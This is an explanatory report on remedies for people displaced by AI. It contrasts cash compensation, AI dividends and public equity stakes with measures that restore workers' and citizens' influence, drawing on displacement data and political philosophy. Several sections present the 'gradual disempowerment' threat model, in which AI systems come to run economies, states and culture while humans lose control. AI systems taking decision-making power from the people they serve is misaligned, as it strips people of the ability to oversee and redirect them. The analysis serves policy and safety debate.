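# Compensation and restored influence as remedies for AI displacement

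## What people lose when AI replaces them, and the remedies on offer

Artificial intelligence (AI) displaces people when firms, public bodies or customers use it for work that people used to do. Displacement can be a layoff, a hire that a firm never makes, or a commission that an illustrator never gets. Most of the remedies that politicians and technology executives now propose are material: income support, retraining, royalties, a share in company profits, or a universal basic income (UBI), which is a regular cash payment to everyone, with no work requirement or means test. These remedies are forms of compensation, which gives people money or other goods in place of what they lost.

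Work gives people influence as well as money. Workers can strike or quit, they pay much of the tax that funds their governments, and some of them write the songs, articles and lessons from which others learn what to value. If AI takes over the work, people may lose this influence along with their wages. Restoration would give the influence back. Whether a payment does this depends on whether its recipients can use it to change decisions, whether the payer can withdraw it, and whether it reaches anyone beyond the displaced workers. It is an open question whether compensation repairs the loss of influence, leaves it unchanged, or makes people more willing to accept it.

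### Four losses

The most visible loss is income, which includes wages, freelance fees and, in many countries, the health insurance or pension that comes with a job.

Bargaining power at work is the ability to get better terms, or to change an employer's mind, because the employer would find it hard to do without you. Workers can lose it before they lose any income, and even if they keep their jobs. A translator whose agency could switch to software tomorrow is in a poor position to ask for a raise, even if the agency never switches.

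Civic leverage is citizens' ability to make governments and firms respond to them. Cultural influence is people's ability to shape which works, ideas and values their society makes and spreads.

A person can lose or regain one of the four without the others. Generous severance restores a laid-off designer's income for a while, but nothing else. Pensioners have no bargaining power at work, yet politicians court them, so people can leave the workforce and keep some political influence. But pensioners live in countries where other people's work still pays for the state. The worry about AI concerns a country where people's work no longer does.

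### Explicit and implicit influence

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, tie these losses together with a distinction between two ways in which people steer economies, states and cultures. Explicit influence is what people use on purpose: they vote, strike, boycott a company, publish a criticism. Implicit influence is what people have because firms, states and cultures cannot function without their work, taxes and attention. (The paper's own word is "alignment", meaning how far a system delivers what people want.)

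People exert implicit influence without intending to. Kulveit and colleagues note that consumer spending makes up around 70% of US gross domestic product (GDP) and payments for labor around 60%, so a business that wants to grow has to sell things people will buy and offer work people will do. They also argue that governments' need for taxpayers, soldiers and officials gave rulers a reason to build schools and extend political rights. Even a police state needs people to serve as police, and they may refuse orders. Ideas have also depended on people, because a belief that ruined the communities holding it tended to vanish with them.

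AI could weaken the influence people have through both strikes and voting. A strike hurts an employer only if the employer cannot replace the strikers. The right to vote does not depend on having a job, but the argument is that governments heed voters partly because they rely on citizens for revenue, administration and policing, and that they will rely on them less once AI supplies these. Kulveit and colleagues point to rentier states, which live on income such as oil rents and depend little on taxing their citizens.

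This step is the most open to doubt. Courts, constitutions and party competition also hold governments to account, and it is hard to say how much of their force comes from the state's dependence on its citizens. Kulveit and colleagues say this is because no one has ever seen a society without that dependence.

### Relative and absolute disempowerment

The same paper distinguishes two outcomes, one of which is absolute disempowerment, where people struggle to meet basic needs even though the economy looks rich. Firms running AI systems might outbid households for land, energy and raw materials, or markets might stop producing goods that only people want, because people account for too small a share of spending.

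In relative disempowerment, people stay well off in absolute terms while their share of influence shrinks. Kulveit and colleagues describe an economy in which labor's share of GDP falls toward zero and people still gain from growth, through capital they own, government redistribution or a UBI. Even so, "their role in economic decision-making would diminish", and strong growth might hide the shift. In politics, elections would continue while officials relied on AI systems to draft and implement laws. The paper compares the effect on culture to the situation of Indigenous peoples in North America, many of whose artists have better tools and wider audiences than before, while their cultures remain marginal within the states around them.

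Relative disempowerment is harder to remedy with compensation than absolute disempowerment. A payment large enough to keep every household comfortable would prevent absolute disempowerment for as long as it lasted and kept its purchasing power, but it could leave relative disempowerment unchanged. Whether that would be a serious loss depends partly on values, and someone who cares mainly about living standards may not mind. Kulveit and colleagues consider it a serious loss because people who cannot direct resources cannot choose their own future, however well they live.

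### How far displacement has gone by late 2026

Nothing on that scale has happened yet. The best-documented change is that employers are hiring fewer young people for jobs that AI can do or help with.

*No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) tracked US employment through June 2026 using records from the payroll processor ADP. It found no economy-wide displacement. Among workers aged 22 to 25, however, employment in the occupations most exposed to AI was about 19% lower than if it had kept pace with that of their peers in less exposed occupations, up from a gap of 15% a year earlier. Employment in the more exposed group had fallen about 11% since November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, while employment in the less exposed group had grown about 10%. The gap came mostly from firms hiring fewer young people rather than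 from layoffs, and it was concentrated in occupations where people use AI to automate tasks rather than to help with them. Experienced workers showed no comparable gap.

France looks similar. *Generative AI*, a study by Bergeaud, Bertheau and colleagues for the Banque de France, the country's central bank, reported in October 2026 that permanent hires of young people had fallen more in occupations exposed to AI. According to Journal du Net's *Les embauches en CDI des jeunes actifs reculent dans les métiers exposés*, the study found that permanent hires of people aged 21 to 29 fell 28.3% in the most exposed occupations between November 2022 and March 2026, against 7.5% in the least exposed. For software developers of that age, the drop was 42%. Yet total employment at firms that use AI heavily did not differ significantly from employment elsewhere, partly because fewer people were leaving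 their jobs.

Neither study shows that AI caused the change. Brynjolfsson and colleagues call their results descriptive. They acknowledge that the gap shrinks when they account for education and that some trends began before generative AI was widely used. Alliancy's *Les recrutements des jeunes décrochent dans les métiers exposés* points out that the French researchers measured firms' use of AI only in early 2026, long after hiring had started to diverge. It also mentions Danish research that found changes in how tasks were organized but no detectable average loss of earnings or hours.

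Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, found no rise in unemployment among new US graduates in the summer of 2026, even when they counted people who wanted a job but had stopped looking. Hiring in exposed occupations can fall while unemployment stays flat, because a graduate whom no software firm hires may take a job in a less exposed occupation. She has still lost something that the unemployment rate does not measure.

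Economists disagree about what comes next. Ryan Bourne of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, told Semafor in April 2026 that people will move to other work as machines take over some tasks. He based this on comparative advantage, the principle that even if machines could do everything better, it would make sense to leave people the tasks where the machines' advantage is smallest. Kulveit and colleagues reply to this kind of argument that earlier machines automated narrow tasks and left people the more complex ones, whereas AI may compete across nearly all cognitive work. In their simplified model, wages rise for a while and then collapse before automation is complete. If that model is roughly right, calm aggregate figures in 2026 are weak evidence about the 2030s. The figures are still evidence against the claim that mass displacement has already arrived.

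### Who organizes, and what they ask for

The pattern of missing hires also affects who will protest. The economist Mancur Olson argued in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) that a shared interest is not enough to make people act together. In a large group, each member gains little from success, has little effect on the outcome, and benefits whether or not she helped, so most members leave the effort to others. In a small group where each member stands to lose a great deal, a member can find it worth paying for a lawyer or a campaign even if some colleagues contribute nothing. Dockworkers at a single port are concentrated losers of this kind. Graduates who never received an offer are diffuse losers who have no common workplace, and most of them cannot know whether AI had anything to do with the rejection.

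Organized groups also have reasons to ask for money in particular. A union or guild can limit a payment to its own members, which helps it recruit, while a public say over how firms deploy AI would benefit everyone, including those who did nothing to win it. Money is also easy to divide and count. It suits firms and governments too, because they can pay without giving up control of the decision that caused the loss. This is only a tendency, and unions have often bargained over staffing and machinery as well as pay, but it suggests that compensation will attract organized support sooner than restored influence will.

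Large but unorganized majorities already struggle to influence AI policy. Gioino (2026), in *'Give the American people a say in how AI develops'*, cites an early 2026 Annenberg Public Policy Center survey in which 65% of Americans, including 53% of Republicans, thought the government had done too little to regulate AI. She compares this with gun control, where Congress rarely acts on what most voters want.

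Her main subject is Alex Bores, a New York state legislator who co-wrote the state's AI safety law and ran for Congress in 2026. Leading the Future, a political fund backed by OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, spent more than $7.6 million against him, and he lost. A group that received $20 million from Anthropic, the maker of the AI model Claude, also spent money to support him.

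### The proposals

Bores also wrote the most detailed plan for paying displaced workers, the AI Dividend. Axios' *Alex Bores rolls out "AI dividend" plan to share AI wealth* (2026) quotes his campaign memo, which called it "an insurance policy". The money would come from a tax on tokens (the small units of text by which AI firms meter use), from government stakes in the leading AI companies, and from changes to tax rules that favor investment in AI over hiring. According to El HuffPost's *La idea de Alex Bores para la era de la IA*, the stakes would work like warrants, giving the government the right to buy shares at a price fixed in advance and so to profit if the companies soared. Bores argues that the public can get such a deal more easily now than after a few firms have become too powerful to challenge.

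Payments would start only after one of the economic triggers listed in Citizens Union's *AI Is Moving Fast*: a sustained fall in labor force participation, squeezed wages in affected sectors, or rapid AI-driven productivity growth without matching job growth. Revenue would go to direct payments, retraining and education, and the public bodies that oversee AI. The changes in the US and French data probably would not set off the participation or wage triggers, because the damage so far consists of reduced hiring in particular occupations, and Brynjolfsson and colleagues find it in employment more than in base pay. The young people now losing out could wait a long time for this insurance to pay.

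After his defeat, Bores founded a nonprofit, Who Decides, which had raised $10 million by its launch in September 2026. Its stated aim is to give the public a say in how AI develops, which is closer to restoring people's influence than the dividend was.

Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont went further on ownership. His American AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Act, announced in June 2026, would impose a one-time tax equal to 50% of a company's equity, payable in shares, according to Leddy's *Sanders calls for tax on 'systemically important AI activity,' payable in equity*. The tax would apply to companies with at least $200 million in annual AI revenue, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders unveils AI "tax" plan* (2026). Seven commissioners, nominated by the president and confirmed by the Senate, would run the fund and pay Americans a 5% dividend each year.

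LPE Project's *What a Tax on AI Can Teach the Left* values the stake at roughly $7 trillion. The dividend would then be $350 billion a year, or about $1,000 for each of some 340 million Americans, which matches the figure in Morales (2026), *Bernie Sanders files bill proposing 50% public ownership of US AI firms*. Unlike a cash program, the fund would also have influence over how the companies are run, but its commissioners would exercise that influence, not the people receiving the dividend.

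The Trump administration has also shown interest in public stakes. According to Morales, Vice President JD Vance said that Trump supports giving Americans a stake in AI companies and prefers "pre-distribution", or spreading ownership in advance, to handing out cash. David Sacks, the White House's former lead adviser on AI, called Sanders's version a "stupidity tax" and a step toward nationalization (Ma, 2026, *Former AI czar calls Sanders' proposal for government equity a 'stupidity tax'*).

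Elon Musk wants cash payments larger than a basic income, which he calls universal high income. In June 2026 he proposed that the Treasury pay Americans directly, and argued that AI and robots would raise output enough to prevent inflation (Mullick, 2026, *Elon Musk proposes direct Treasury payments to Americans in AI-driven economy*). The plan depends on an increase in output that has not yet happened. At the White House in late September, he called universal high income the most likely result of AI (Stanciuc, 2026, *"AI, or SI, pardon me" will give you better healthcare*).

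According to Semafor, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, endorses a similar concept, but his earlier proposal put more emphasis on ownership. In a 2021 essay, *Moore's Law for Everything*, he suggested a fund that would distribute company shares and money to every adult citizen. Large companies would pay a yearly tax into the fund in shares, and landowners would pay a tax in money.

Other proposals deal mainly with how to raise the money. Fortune (2026) reported in September on a bill to tax AI tokens and spend the proceeds on jobs. Bill Gates has called for taxes on tokens and robots, arguing that the current tax system pushes firms to replace people. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has said that AI-driven unemployment could require new taxes and ways of sharing equity.

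Some of the money may come as gifts. In October 2026 Musk promised one SpaceX share to every child in the United States. Popular Information's *Beware of AI billionaires bearing gifts* valued each share at about $146 and the whole gift at around $10.5 billion. According to *Big Tech plans 'universal basic income' fund* (2026), a hostile commentary in the conservative outlet The Blaze, Anthropic has pledged 5% of its shares to a public benefit fund that might make "direct distributions to specific populations", though the terms could still change.

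The usual objection to the larger plans is their cost. Bourne calculates that even $1,000 a month for every American would cost $3.7 trillion a year, half the current federal budget. The Sanders dividend, drawn from half the equity of the largest AI companies, would cover a little under a tenth of that.

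## The difference between compensating a loss and restoring influence

If a government funded one of these plans and paid each displaced worker as much as she used to earn, she would have her income back. Whether she regained anything else would depend on what the payment replaced.

Compensation gives people something in place of what they lost, while restoration gives them back the power to affect decisions, such as whom a firm hires, what a government taxes or which books a publisher brings out. Both can be partial. Severance worth half a year's pay compensates a little, and a works council (a body of elected staff representatives) that can delay a layoff but not stop it restores a little influence. Restoration does not have to bring back the old job, or even the old source of power. A translator who could once threaten to quit regains influence if she now shares a legal right to block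 her agency from switching to software.

A model in *The Economic Benefits and Costs of AI* (2026) comes close to pure compensation. It divides workers into winners, whose wages rise as AI improves because it complements their work, and losers, whose wages fall because it substitutes for them. The paper then calculates the tax on the winners that would leave the losers exactly as well off as before. As adoption spreads, the wage gap widens, so the tax has to take a growing share of the winners' pay. The transfer gives the losers no say over how firms use AI.

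### Goodin's two kinds of compensation

"Theories of Compensation", a 1989 article that the philosopher Robert Goodin reprinted in *Utilitarianism as a Public Philosophy*, is a good place to start on what a payment can and cannot replace. For Goodin, full compensation is an exact equivalent of the loss, but one thing can be equivalent to another in two ways.

Means-replacing compensation gives people new means to the same ends. Giving someone an artificial leg is an attempt at this, as is replacing a wrecked Ford Fiesta with another one, since mass-produced cars are much alike. Ends-displacing compensation leaves people as well off as before by serving a different end. Goodin's example is a Mediterranean cruise for someone in mourning. A photographer who loses a couple's wedding pictures and pays for them to have a weekend away is also offering this kind of compensation.

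Welfare economists usually treat compensating a loss and restoring influence as interchangeable. If a person values what she has now as much as what she had before, they place both on one indifference curve, a line joining bundles of goods that she likes equally, and they do not mind where on the line she ends up. Goodin replies that people can be indifferent for different reasons. A traveler may not care whether she takes the high road or the low road because both lead to the same city, or whether she goes to Glasgow or Edinburgh because she would enjoy either. If she sets out for Glasgow and somebody drives her to Edinburgh, she may have just as good a time, but somebody else has changed her plans.

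Goodin gives two reasons to object to ends-displacing compensation. People's projects are connected over time, and a life loses some of its unity when outsiders swap one project for another. People are also entitled to choose their own projects. If someone sells your house without asking you, getting a price you would have accepted does not excuse it. Goodin grants that people often part willingly with irreplaceable things, as painters do when they sell their work, but he objects to forced trades. He thinks ends-displacing compensation is still better than nothing and that people should get it when no closer substitute is available, but that paying it cannot justify a policy that would otherwise be wrong.

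Some everyday behavior fits the distinction. Thieves stole a Constable painting worth £100,000 that was insured for only £2,000. The vicar explained that nobody had meant to sell the picture and nobody could replace it, so there was no point in insuring it for its full value. When a commission on a third London airport asked residents what sum would just compensate them for moving away, 8% said that no sum would. Goodin doubts that they would have been worse off with £5 million, and suggests they meant that money does not replace lost friends. Bores presented his AI Dividend as insurance, which works well for things that money can replace, such as wages.

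A monthly payment equal to a lost wage is means-replacing for the wage, since the recipient can pay the same rent and buy the same food. The same payment is ends-displacing for lost influence. If she used to help set the shift pattern through her union, the money lets her do something else she enjoys, but other people set the shifts. Goodin gives an example close to civic leverage. Damages paid to someone who can no longer walk do not get him into the city council meetings he used to attend, but a wheelchair ramp does. Goodin counts the ramp as compensation because he uses the word for more than payments. In this report it counts as restoration, because it gives the man back his chance to affect what the council decides.

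People can disagree about which kind of compensation they are getting. The political theorists Page and Heyward, in *Compensating for Climate Change Loss and Damage* (2017), distinguish a means to an end from a constituent, which is part of the end itself. For Inuit groups in the Arctic, caribou are a means to being fed, and food from a shop could also feed them. But a 2005 petition from Inuit groups also described the hunt as part of what made their communities distinct, and shop food cannot replace that. Page and Heyward think losing a constituent is more serious, other things being equal, because the end suffers even when substitutes are available. They suggest telling the two apart by listening to how people describe the thing. Someone who values it as a constituent will usually tell a longer story about its history and its place among other things they care about.

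Jobs vary in the same way. One illustrator may see commissions as a way to pay the mortgage, while another does the work mostly because he gets to decide what the picture shows. If AI takes both their commissions, the same royalty check nearly makes up for the first illustrator's loss, but it doesn't give the second those decisions back. How much weight his loss deserves depends on whether influence has value of its own.

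Goodin's argument, however, concerns losses that a state forces on people, and he notes that nobody expects compensation for losses from ordinary market activity. Most displacement by AI happens through markets, when a firm buys software or a customer stops calling. So his conclusion about justification applies most directly where a government has chosen the loss, for instance by subsidizing automation or replacing its own staff. But the distinction between the two kinds of compensation does not depend on who caused the loss.

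### Wolff's four remedies

Jonathan Wolff, in *Disability Among Equals* (2004), sorts remedies by what they change. His subject is disability, but his scheme covers disadvantage in general. He argues that what people can do depends on their internal resources, such as health and skill, their external resources, such as money and tools, and the laws, customs and physical surroundings they live among. He compares this third factor to the rules of a game. Changing any of the three can improve a person's opportunities, and because external resources can be given with or without conditions, Wolff identifies four strategies.

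Personal enhancement, which includes retraining, changes the person through education, training or medical treatment. Cash compensation, such as a UBI, gives people money to spend as they like. Targeted resource enhancement gives people something for a particular use, such as a computer that a student with a learning disability may use for study but may not treat as her own property. Assistive tools also belong in this category, such as a speech reader for a blind clerk or an AI drafting program that a public agency lends to freelance copywriters.

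Status enhancement changes the rules so that people can do better with the resources they already have. One example would be a law requiring employers to negotiate with staff before handing their work to AI. *Disability in a society of equals* gives the example of Britain changing the standard colors of domestic electric wires, apparently so that people with common forms of color blindness could change their own plugs.

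Wolff accepts that personal enhancement often looks like the most efficient choice, because skills are adaptable and serve many purposes. He argues that changing the rules helps people without singling them out, and protects those who may need it later as well as those who need it now. But changing the rules can be very expensive and slow, and sometimes it is plainly the wrong answer. For example, few people would want society to adapt to illiteracy when it could teach people to read.

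He also describes a conflict between the two strategies. In a society where women need conventional good looks to get a decent job, a young graduate may reasonably want cosmetic surgery, even though she knows it reinforces the norm for other women. If she refused on her own, nothing would change. Retraining can be similar. A worker who retrains because software has taken over her occupation is probably acting sensibly, and her refusal would not stop the software. But however many people retrain, employers remain as free to automate as they were before.

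Restoring workers' influence mostly means changing rules, but many rule changes don't restore it. *Meeting the Coming Wave* (2026), a study of the politics of AI and work across 33 parliaments, separates compensation from what it calls conditioning technological change. The paper points out that theories of politics centered on compensation miss the power workers lose while they still have their jobs, for example when an algorithm starts to monitor their tasks. Its examples of conditioning are worker voice, safeguards, limits on surveillance, moratoria and robot taxes. Of these, only worker voice gives workers a continuing part in decisions. A moratorium might save more jobs, but the legislature that imposed it would decide when to lift it.

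### Three tests of restoration

It helps, then, to look past the type of remedy and put three questions to each one.

The first test is **say**, meaning whether the holder can change a decision. People have influence when things turn out differently because of what they wanted, so a right to receive information, or to speak at a meeting whose outcome is already fixed, does not count for much. One voter almost never decides an election alone, so the test should be whether the holders could change the decision by acting together. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, treat permanent disempowerment as possible despite "continued biological survival and material prosperity". They add that handing decisions to AI is not by itself permanent disempowerment, because people may keep effective decision rights, the option of replacing the system, and institutions able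 to revise the arrangement.

The second is **security**, or whether the payer can withdraw the remedy at will. Wolff counts security as part of how well off a person is. A day laborer or an adjunct professor may have work today but lives with the threat of losing it, along with everything the wage pays for. Wolff thinks that exposure to exceptional risk is a disadvantage even if the harm never arrives, though he concedes that this is hard to prove. Security matters to influence for a more practical reason. People are reluctant to use a power against whoever can take it away, so a power that the payer can revoke will be weakest when its holder and the payer disagree.

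The third is **reach**, or whether the influence extends beyond the displaced group and its own jobs. Kulveit and colleagues argue that the economy, the state and the culture affect one another, so firms can use the wealth they gain from replacing people to shape policy and public opinion, which brings them more wealth. A group that controls only its own workplace can therefore still lose in the legislature. Dockworkers who win a veto over automated cranes gain influence, which is secure if the contract is firm, but the veto doesn't help the graduates whom firms never hired. A change in the general rules could help those graduates without anyone having to identify them as victims.

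Reach should be measured by how many people gain a say. A universal basic income (UBI) goes to everybody, which is a strength as income support, but paying everybody does not give them influence if no say comes with the money. All three tests also need judgment about degree, because most rights can be withdrawn by somebody with enough effort.

### Two hard cases

A call center agent whose union had negotiated limits on how closely the company could monitor its staff might lose her job to a chatbot. If the state then pays for her to train as a heating technician, she might earn the same wage at a small firm with no union.

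The course has replaced her means of earning a living, which is the kind of compensation Goodin considers better. It has also given her work that an employer needs, which a check could not do. If technicians are scarce, she may have more individual bargaining power than she had in the call center, because she can credibly threaten to leave. But she has lost the ability to act with her colleagues. If the firm starts tracking its vans or lets software assign the jobs, she can complain or quit, but no contract obliges the owner to negotiate. The course therefore restores only part of her say at work, and how much depends on the labor market.

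The technician can still end up with nothing even though nobody can take back her skill, because her training will keep its value only while machines cannot do what she learned. Wolff cites a similar case from the philosopher Anita Silvers. When Microsoft moved from the DOS operating system to Windows, nobody took away the screen readers that visually impaired people used, but the software did not run on the new system, and many could not work until compatible versions arrived. The technician passes the test for security as worded, since the payer has no power over her, but she remains insecure in Wolff's broader sense.

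The technician has influence over the terms of only one job. Unlike a recipient of income support, she also contributes to the implicit influence that citizens have over the state, because she again pays tax on earnings and does work that other people depend on. But her contribution is tiny, and she cannot direct it.

Now suppose a citizen has never lost a job, and the government has opened an account for her that holds shares in an AI company. The company pays a dividend into the account each year. If the shares carry no votes, or if someone else casts the votes for her, as the commissioners of the Sanders fund would, she cannot change what the company does. If citizens cast the votes themselves and together own enough shares, they could replace the directors.

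The security of the account depends on who legally owns the shares. If she does, a government would have to expropriate her to take them back, and courts in most democracies make that difficult. If the account is only an entry in a public program, a later legislature can close it. In either case, the company's directors normally decide each year whether to pay a dividend, so her income is less secure than her ownership.

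Any votes she has would matter for much more than her own job, since the company's products affect other people's work in many industries. But they would cover only one company and give her no direct say over the state. They also might not help displaced workers, because her dividend rises when the company sells more automation, so she and her fellow shareholders could decide to speed up displacement. A remedy that passes the three tests gives people influence, but they may use it badly.

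Small changes would alter both conclusions. If a fund run jointly by the union and employers had offered the agent the same course and placed her in a firm with a union contract, the contract would have given her a stronger say. A voting share compensates through its dividend and restores influence through its vote. A labor agreement can also do both if it provides severance pay and requires union consent to automation. Whether retraining or a dividend restores influence therefore depends on the terms that come with it, and two programs with the same name can differ completely.

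### Whether money is influence

This distinction between money and power may seem too sharp. People with money can fund a campaign, support a strike or stop buying from a company they dislike. Kulveit and colleagues count donations, and purchases that reflect people's values, as explicit influence. If income makes all of these possible, a large enough payment restores influence even if no one intended it to.

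The objection is partly right. If 7,600 people each gave up one year's dividend from the Sanders fund, they could roughly match what Leading the Future spent against Bores. At that scale, the difficulty of organizing is a bigger obstacle to matching the lobby than a lack of cash. *Beyond Automation* (2025) argues that a UBI would also guard against the erosion of bargaining power. Someone with a guaranteed income can turn down a bad offer, and strikers who can pay their rent can hold out longer. That helps as long as the employer needs somebody to accept the offer or return to work. The same paper says a UBI would leave other causes of inequality in place, including managers' over-reliance on AI output and the lack of transparency in how AI systems reach conclusions.

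The influence money buys can depend on its absolute amount or on its share of the total. A strike fund has to cover the strikers' groceries and rent, however rich the employer is. Political campaigns bid against each other for the same airtime and attention, so a campaign whose budget doubles while its opponent's grows tenfold can buy less of both. Consumer spending is somewhere in between. Firms will keep making what people can afford if they can sell it at a profit, but new investment tends to follow the largest and fastest-growing sources of demand.

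A UBI can grow in absolute terms while its share of total spending shrinks. In a country with 250 million adults and total spending of $30 trillion a year, a UBI of $12,000 a year per adult would add up to $3 trillion, or 10% of all spending. If the UBI later rose to $18,000 after inflation, each recipient could buy 50% more. But if total spending had meanwhile quadrupled to $120 trillion, mostly because companies that run AI systems were buying chips, energy and services from one another, the payments would come to $4.5 trillion, or 3.75% of the total. Households living on the UBI would be better off than before but would direct a much smaller share of economic activity, which is the economic form of relative disempowerment.

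*Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026) suggests a partial fix: indexing a UBI to total output or the total stock of capital. If the index tracked total spending, the payment in the example would rise to $48,000 and its share would stay at 10%. Recipients would keep the share set by the first payment as long as legislators did not change the index.

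## Can money make up for lost influence?

Suppose that legislators left the index for a UBI alone, and that the payments were generous and never stopped. Philosophers have long argued over whether people in that position would have lost anything important, usually without AI in mind. The case that they would have goes like this:

1. Having a say is valuable apart from the results it brings.
2. Consumption cannot replace that value.
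3. So any payment, however large, leaves part of the loss unrepaired.

Someone can accept this conclusion and still think that the unrepaired part of the loss is small, or that a family behind on its rent should take the money. The second premise also needs a defense, because some things are valuable in themselves and still replaceable. For example, an evening with one friend is worth having for its own sake, but an evening with another friend may fully make up for missing it.

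### Why a say might matter in itself

The political philosopher John Rawls thought that even generous welfare payments would not make a society just. *Justice as Fairness* (Rawls, 2001) compares five kinds of economic system. In one of these, welfare-state capitalism, the government may guarantee everyone a decent minimum, but a small class owns most of the productive assets and controls much of political life. Poorer citizens can still vote, but they lack the "fair value" of their political liberties, meaning a fair chance to hold office and affect elections whatever their wealth.

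In Rawls's view, raising the lowest incomes would probably not equalize political influence, because the public forum has limited space and people with greater means can combine to exclude people with less. He proposed limits on campaign contributions, which would reduce advantages like Leading the Future's spending against Bores. He feared that welfare-state capitalism could produce an underclass that "feels left out and does not participate in the public political culture". He thought a property-owning democracy or a democratic form of socialism could do better. A property-owning democracy would spread capital, education and skills widely from the start instead of topping up incomes afterward.

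A tax-funded UBI resembles the system Rawls rejected, while Altman's plan to give every adult shares is closer to property-owning democracy. But AI would undermine part of property-owning democracy, because skills are among the assets Rawls wanted to spread, and they lose much of their value when machines have them.

Rawls only partly supports the first premise, however. He thought the political liberties generally have less intrinsic value than freedom of conscience, because most people in a modern democracy reasonably give politics a small place in their lives. He was willing to count them as basic even if they serve only to protect the other liberties. Someone who cared only about results could accept most of his case against welfare-state capitalism.

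The philosopher Philip Pettit (2026) supports the premise more directly in *Domination and Subordination*, where he defends an idea of freedom that he traces to the Roman republic. On this view, one person dominates another when she can interfere in the other's choices more or less at will, even if she never does. Pettit's example is an employer who lets staff say what they like at election time but could fire them for speaking out about the government. The staff speak only with the employer's permission. He told Prospect that people who live under someone else's power are unfree even when that person treats them kindly. A household whose income a government or company could cut at will would be in much the same position as the staff.

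Elizabeth Anderson comes closest to the full argument. In *What Is the Point of Equality?* (1999), she criticizes the view that equality means compensating people for undeserved bad luck. She imagines a State Equality Board enclosing letters with its checks, including one that tells people whom nobody wants as a friend that they can console themselves with the material goods provided. Anderson thinks equality concerns how people relate to one another. Equals do not live at the mercy of others, and they take part in governing themselves. She concludes that a remedy should match the injustice, and that "private satisfactions cannot make up for public oppression".

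Anderson also calls unemployment insurance a poor substitute for work, because taking part in production is central to living as an equal. That point applies almost directly to AI displacement. Her sentence about oppression is harder to apply, because a firm that buys software and hires one fewer graduate has not obviously oppressed anybody, even if a million such decisions leave graduates with less power.

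Niko Kolodny (2014) instead argues in *Rule Over None II* that the case for democracy rests on social equality, rather than on giving people what they want, letting them govern themselves or offering them worthwhile civic activities. In *The Pecking Order*, Kolodny (2023) argues that people have a claim not to stand below anyone else. If I have as much opportunity as anyone to influence a decision, I cannot complain that another person's greater influence makes me her inferior. This would explain why a very small share of power could be worth having, provided nobody else's share is larger.

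### The generous guardian

Imagine two islands with the same population and the same consumption per person. On the first, the islanders elect their government and can sue it, protest against it and vote it out. On the second, a guardian makes every public decision. She surveys the islanders and does exactly what they would have voted for, so the two islands have the same schools, taxes and hospitals. The islanders all know that she will never become less generous.

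The two islands have the same results, so anyone who thinks the second lacks something accepts the first premise. Pettit would say that the islanders get what they want only because the guardian wants them to have it. In his example, a resident learns that the state will build a prison near her home. If she shares equally with other citizens in an adequate system for controlling the state, she can reasonably see the decision as tough luck. On the second island, the same prison could be built in the same place, but one person would have made the decision.

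Pettit means that citizens control the state together, through a constitution that they uphold. They could not each control it individually when they disagree. The constitution lets people leave, makes the state treat like cases alike under independent courts, and gives citizens elections and ways to contest what officials do. Each of these limits some power that the state could otherwise use as it pleased.

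Kolodny's view counts less clearly against the guardian. As Pettit describes it, officials can hold great power without making other people their inferiors if they act only for impersonal reasons, live under their own rules and answer to the public, and if citizens have equal influence over them. But Kolodny leaves open whether equal influence is necessary, and a scrupulous guardian who obeyed her own laws and answered publicly for her decisions might meet the other conditions.

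It also matters whether the guardian is a person. Kolodny holds that only a natural person can be someone's superior in the relevant sense. If an AI system governed the second island and no human controlled it, the islanders might have no superior. Pettit's complaint applies to any agent with unchecked power, including a collective one, and a capable enough AI system would presumably count. For now, people own and direct these systems, so both philosophers' objections could apply to those people.

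One weakness of the thought experiment is that nobody has met a guardian like this one. A reader may feel uneasy about the second island because she doubts that the guardian will stay generous, whatever the story stipulates, and that is a worry about results. The story is also hard to keep consistent, because if the guardian stays generous to avoid being removed under a constitution, the islanders have a say after all.

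Some people who would choose the first island at equal consumption would choose the second if it were twice as rich. They could still value self-government for its own sake, but value the extra consumption more. The first premise does not imply that having a say is worth more than any amount of consumption.

### If only results matter

Richard Arneson would probably see nothing wrong with the second island. He argued in a 2004 essay, "Democracy Is Not Intrinsically Just", that political power matters for what it brings about. According to Wikisum's *Arneson*, a set of graduate students' notes, he holds that justice is an independent standard for judging political outcomes, and that democracy has no value beyond its success in meeting that standard. One objection is that people are equals and therefore deserve an equal say. According to *An argument against a basic right to democratic say*,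 a summary of the same essay, Arneson replies that people may be equal in some ways, but they differ greatly in political skill and in how hard they will work at questions of justice. On his view, the reason to give everyone a vote has to be instrumental, for example that it stops corrupt elites from abusing their power.

The instrumentalist view fits much of what people already accept. Few citizens feel wronged because they cannot vote on a judge's verdict or a central bank's interest rate, as long as the judge and the bank do their jobs well. Instrumentalists can also strongly support democracy. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a family of arguments, including John Stuart Mill's, that democracy protects people's interests best because it responds to their judgments more than other forms of government do.

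Another objection is that one person's influence is already close to nil. In an election with a million other voters, each equally likely to vote either way, the chance of an exact tie, which one more vote would break, is about 1 in 1,250. Real voters lean towards one side, and if a candidate's support could equally well be anywhere between 45% and 55%, the chance falls to about 1 in 100,000. Losing so little influence hardly seems serious, and a modest payment would seem to cover it.

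A small payment might make up for one person's lost influence, but it doesn't follow that small payments to everyone would make up for what a population loses. One household's taxes make no real difference to a government's budget, but a government that lost every household's taxes would have to change. Similarly, when one translator loses her job, the state still depends on its citizens about as much as before, but if AI displaces most workers, the state may hardly depend on them at all. Paying each worker what her own influence was worth would cost almost nothing and fall far short of what they had lost together.

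An instrumentalist can agree with all of that, because it shows that a population's influence is important but not whether it is important for its own sake. To defend the first premise against the voting figures, its supporters have to appeal to people's standing as equals. They hold that a millionth share of influence is worth having because it is an equal share, however rarely it decides anything.

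That defense has a problem. Under Kolodny's formal test, two people have equal influence if their votes would be equally likely to decide the outcome, assuming that every pattern of other votes is equally likely. He admits that this assumption is unrealistic, and that a country could pass the test while gerrymandering its districts or permanently outvoting a minority. A country in relative disempowerment could pass it too, since every vote would still count the same. Kolodny also describes a more demanding ideal that covers informal influence, but he thinks it may be impossible to achieve in full. So if a say is valuable because it makes people equals, the formal version leaves out what AI threatens, and no society has ever achieved the fuller one.

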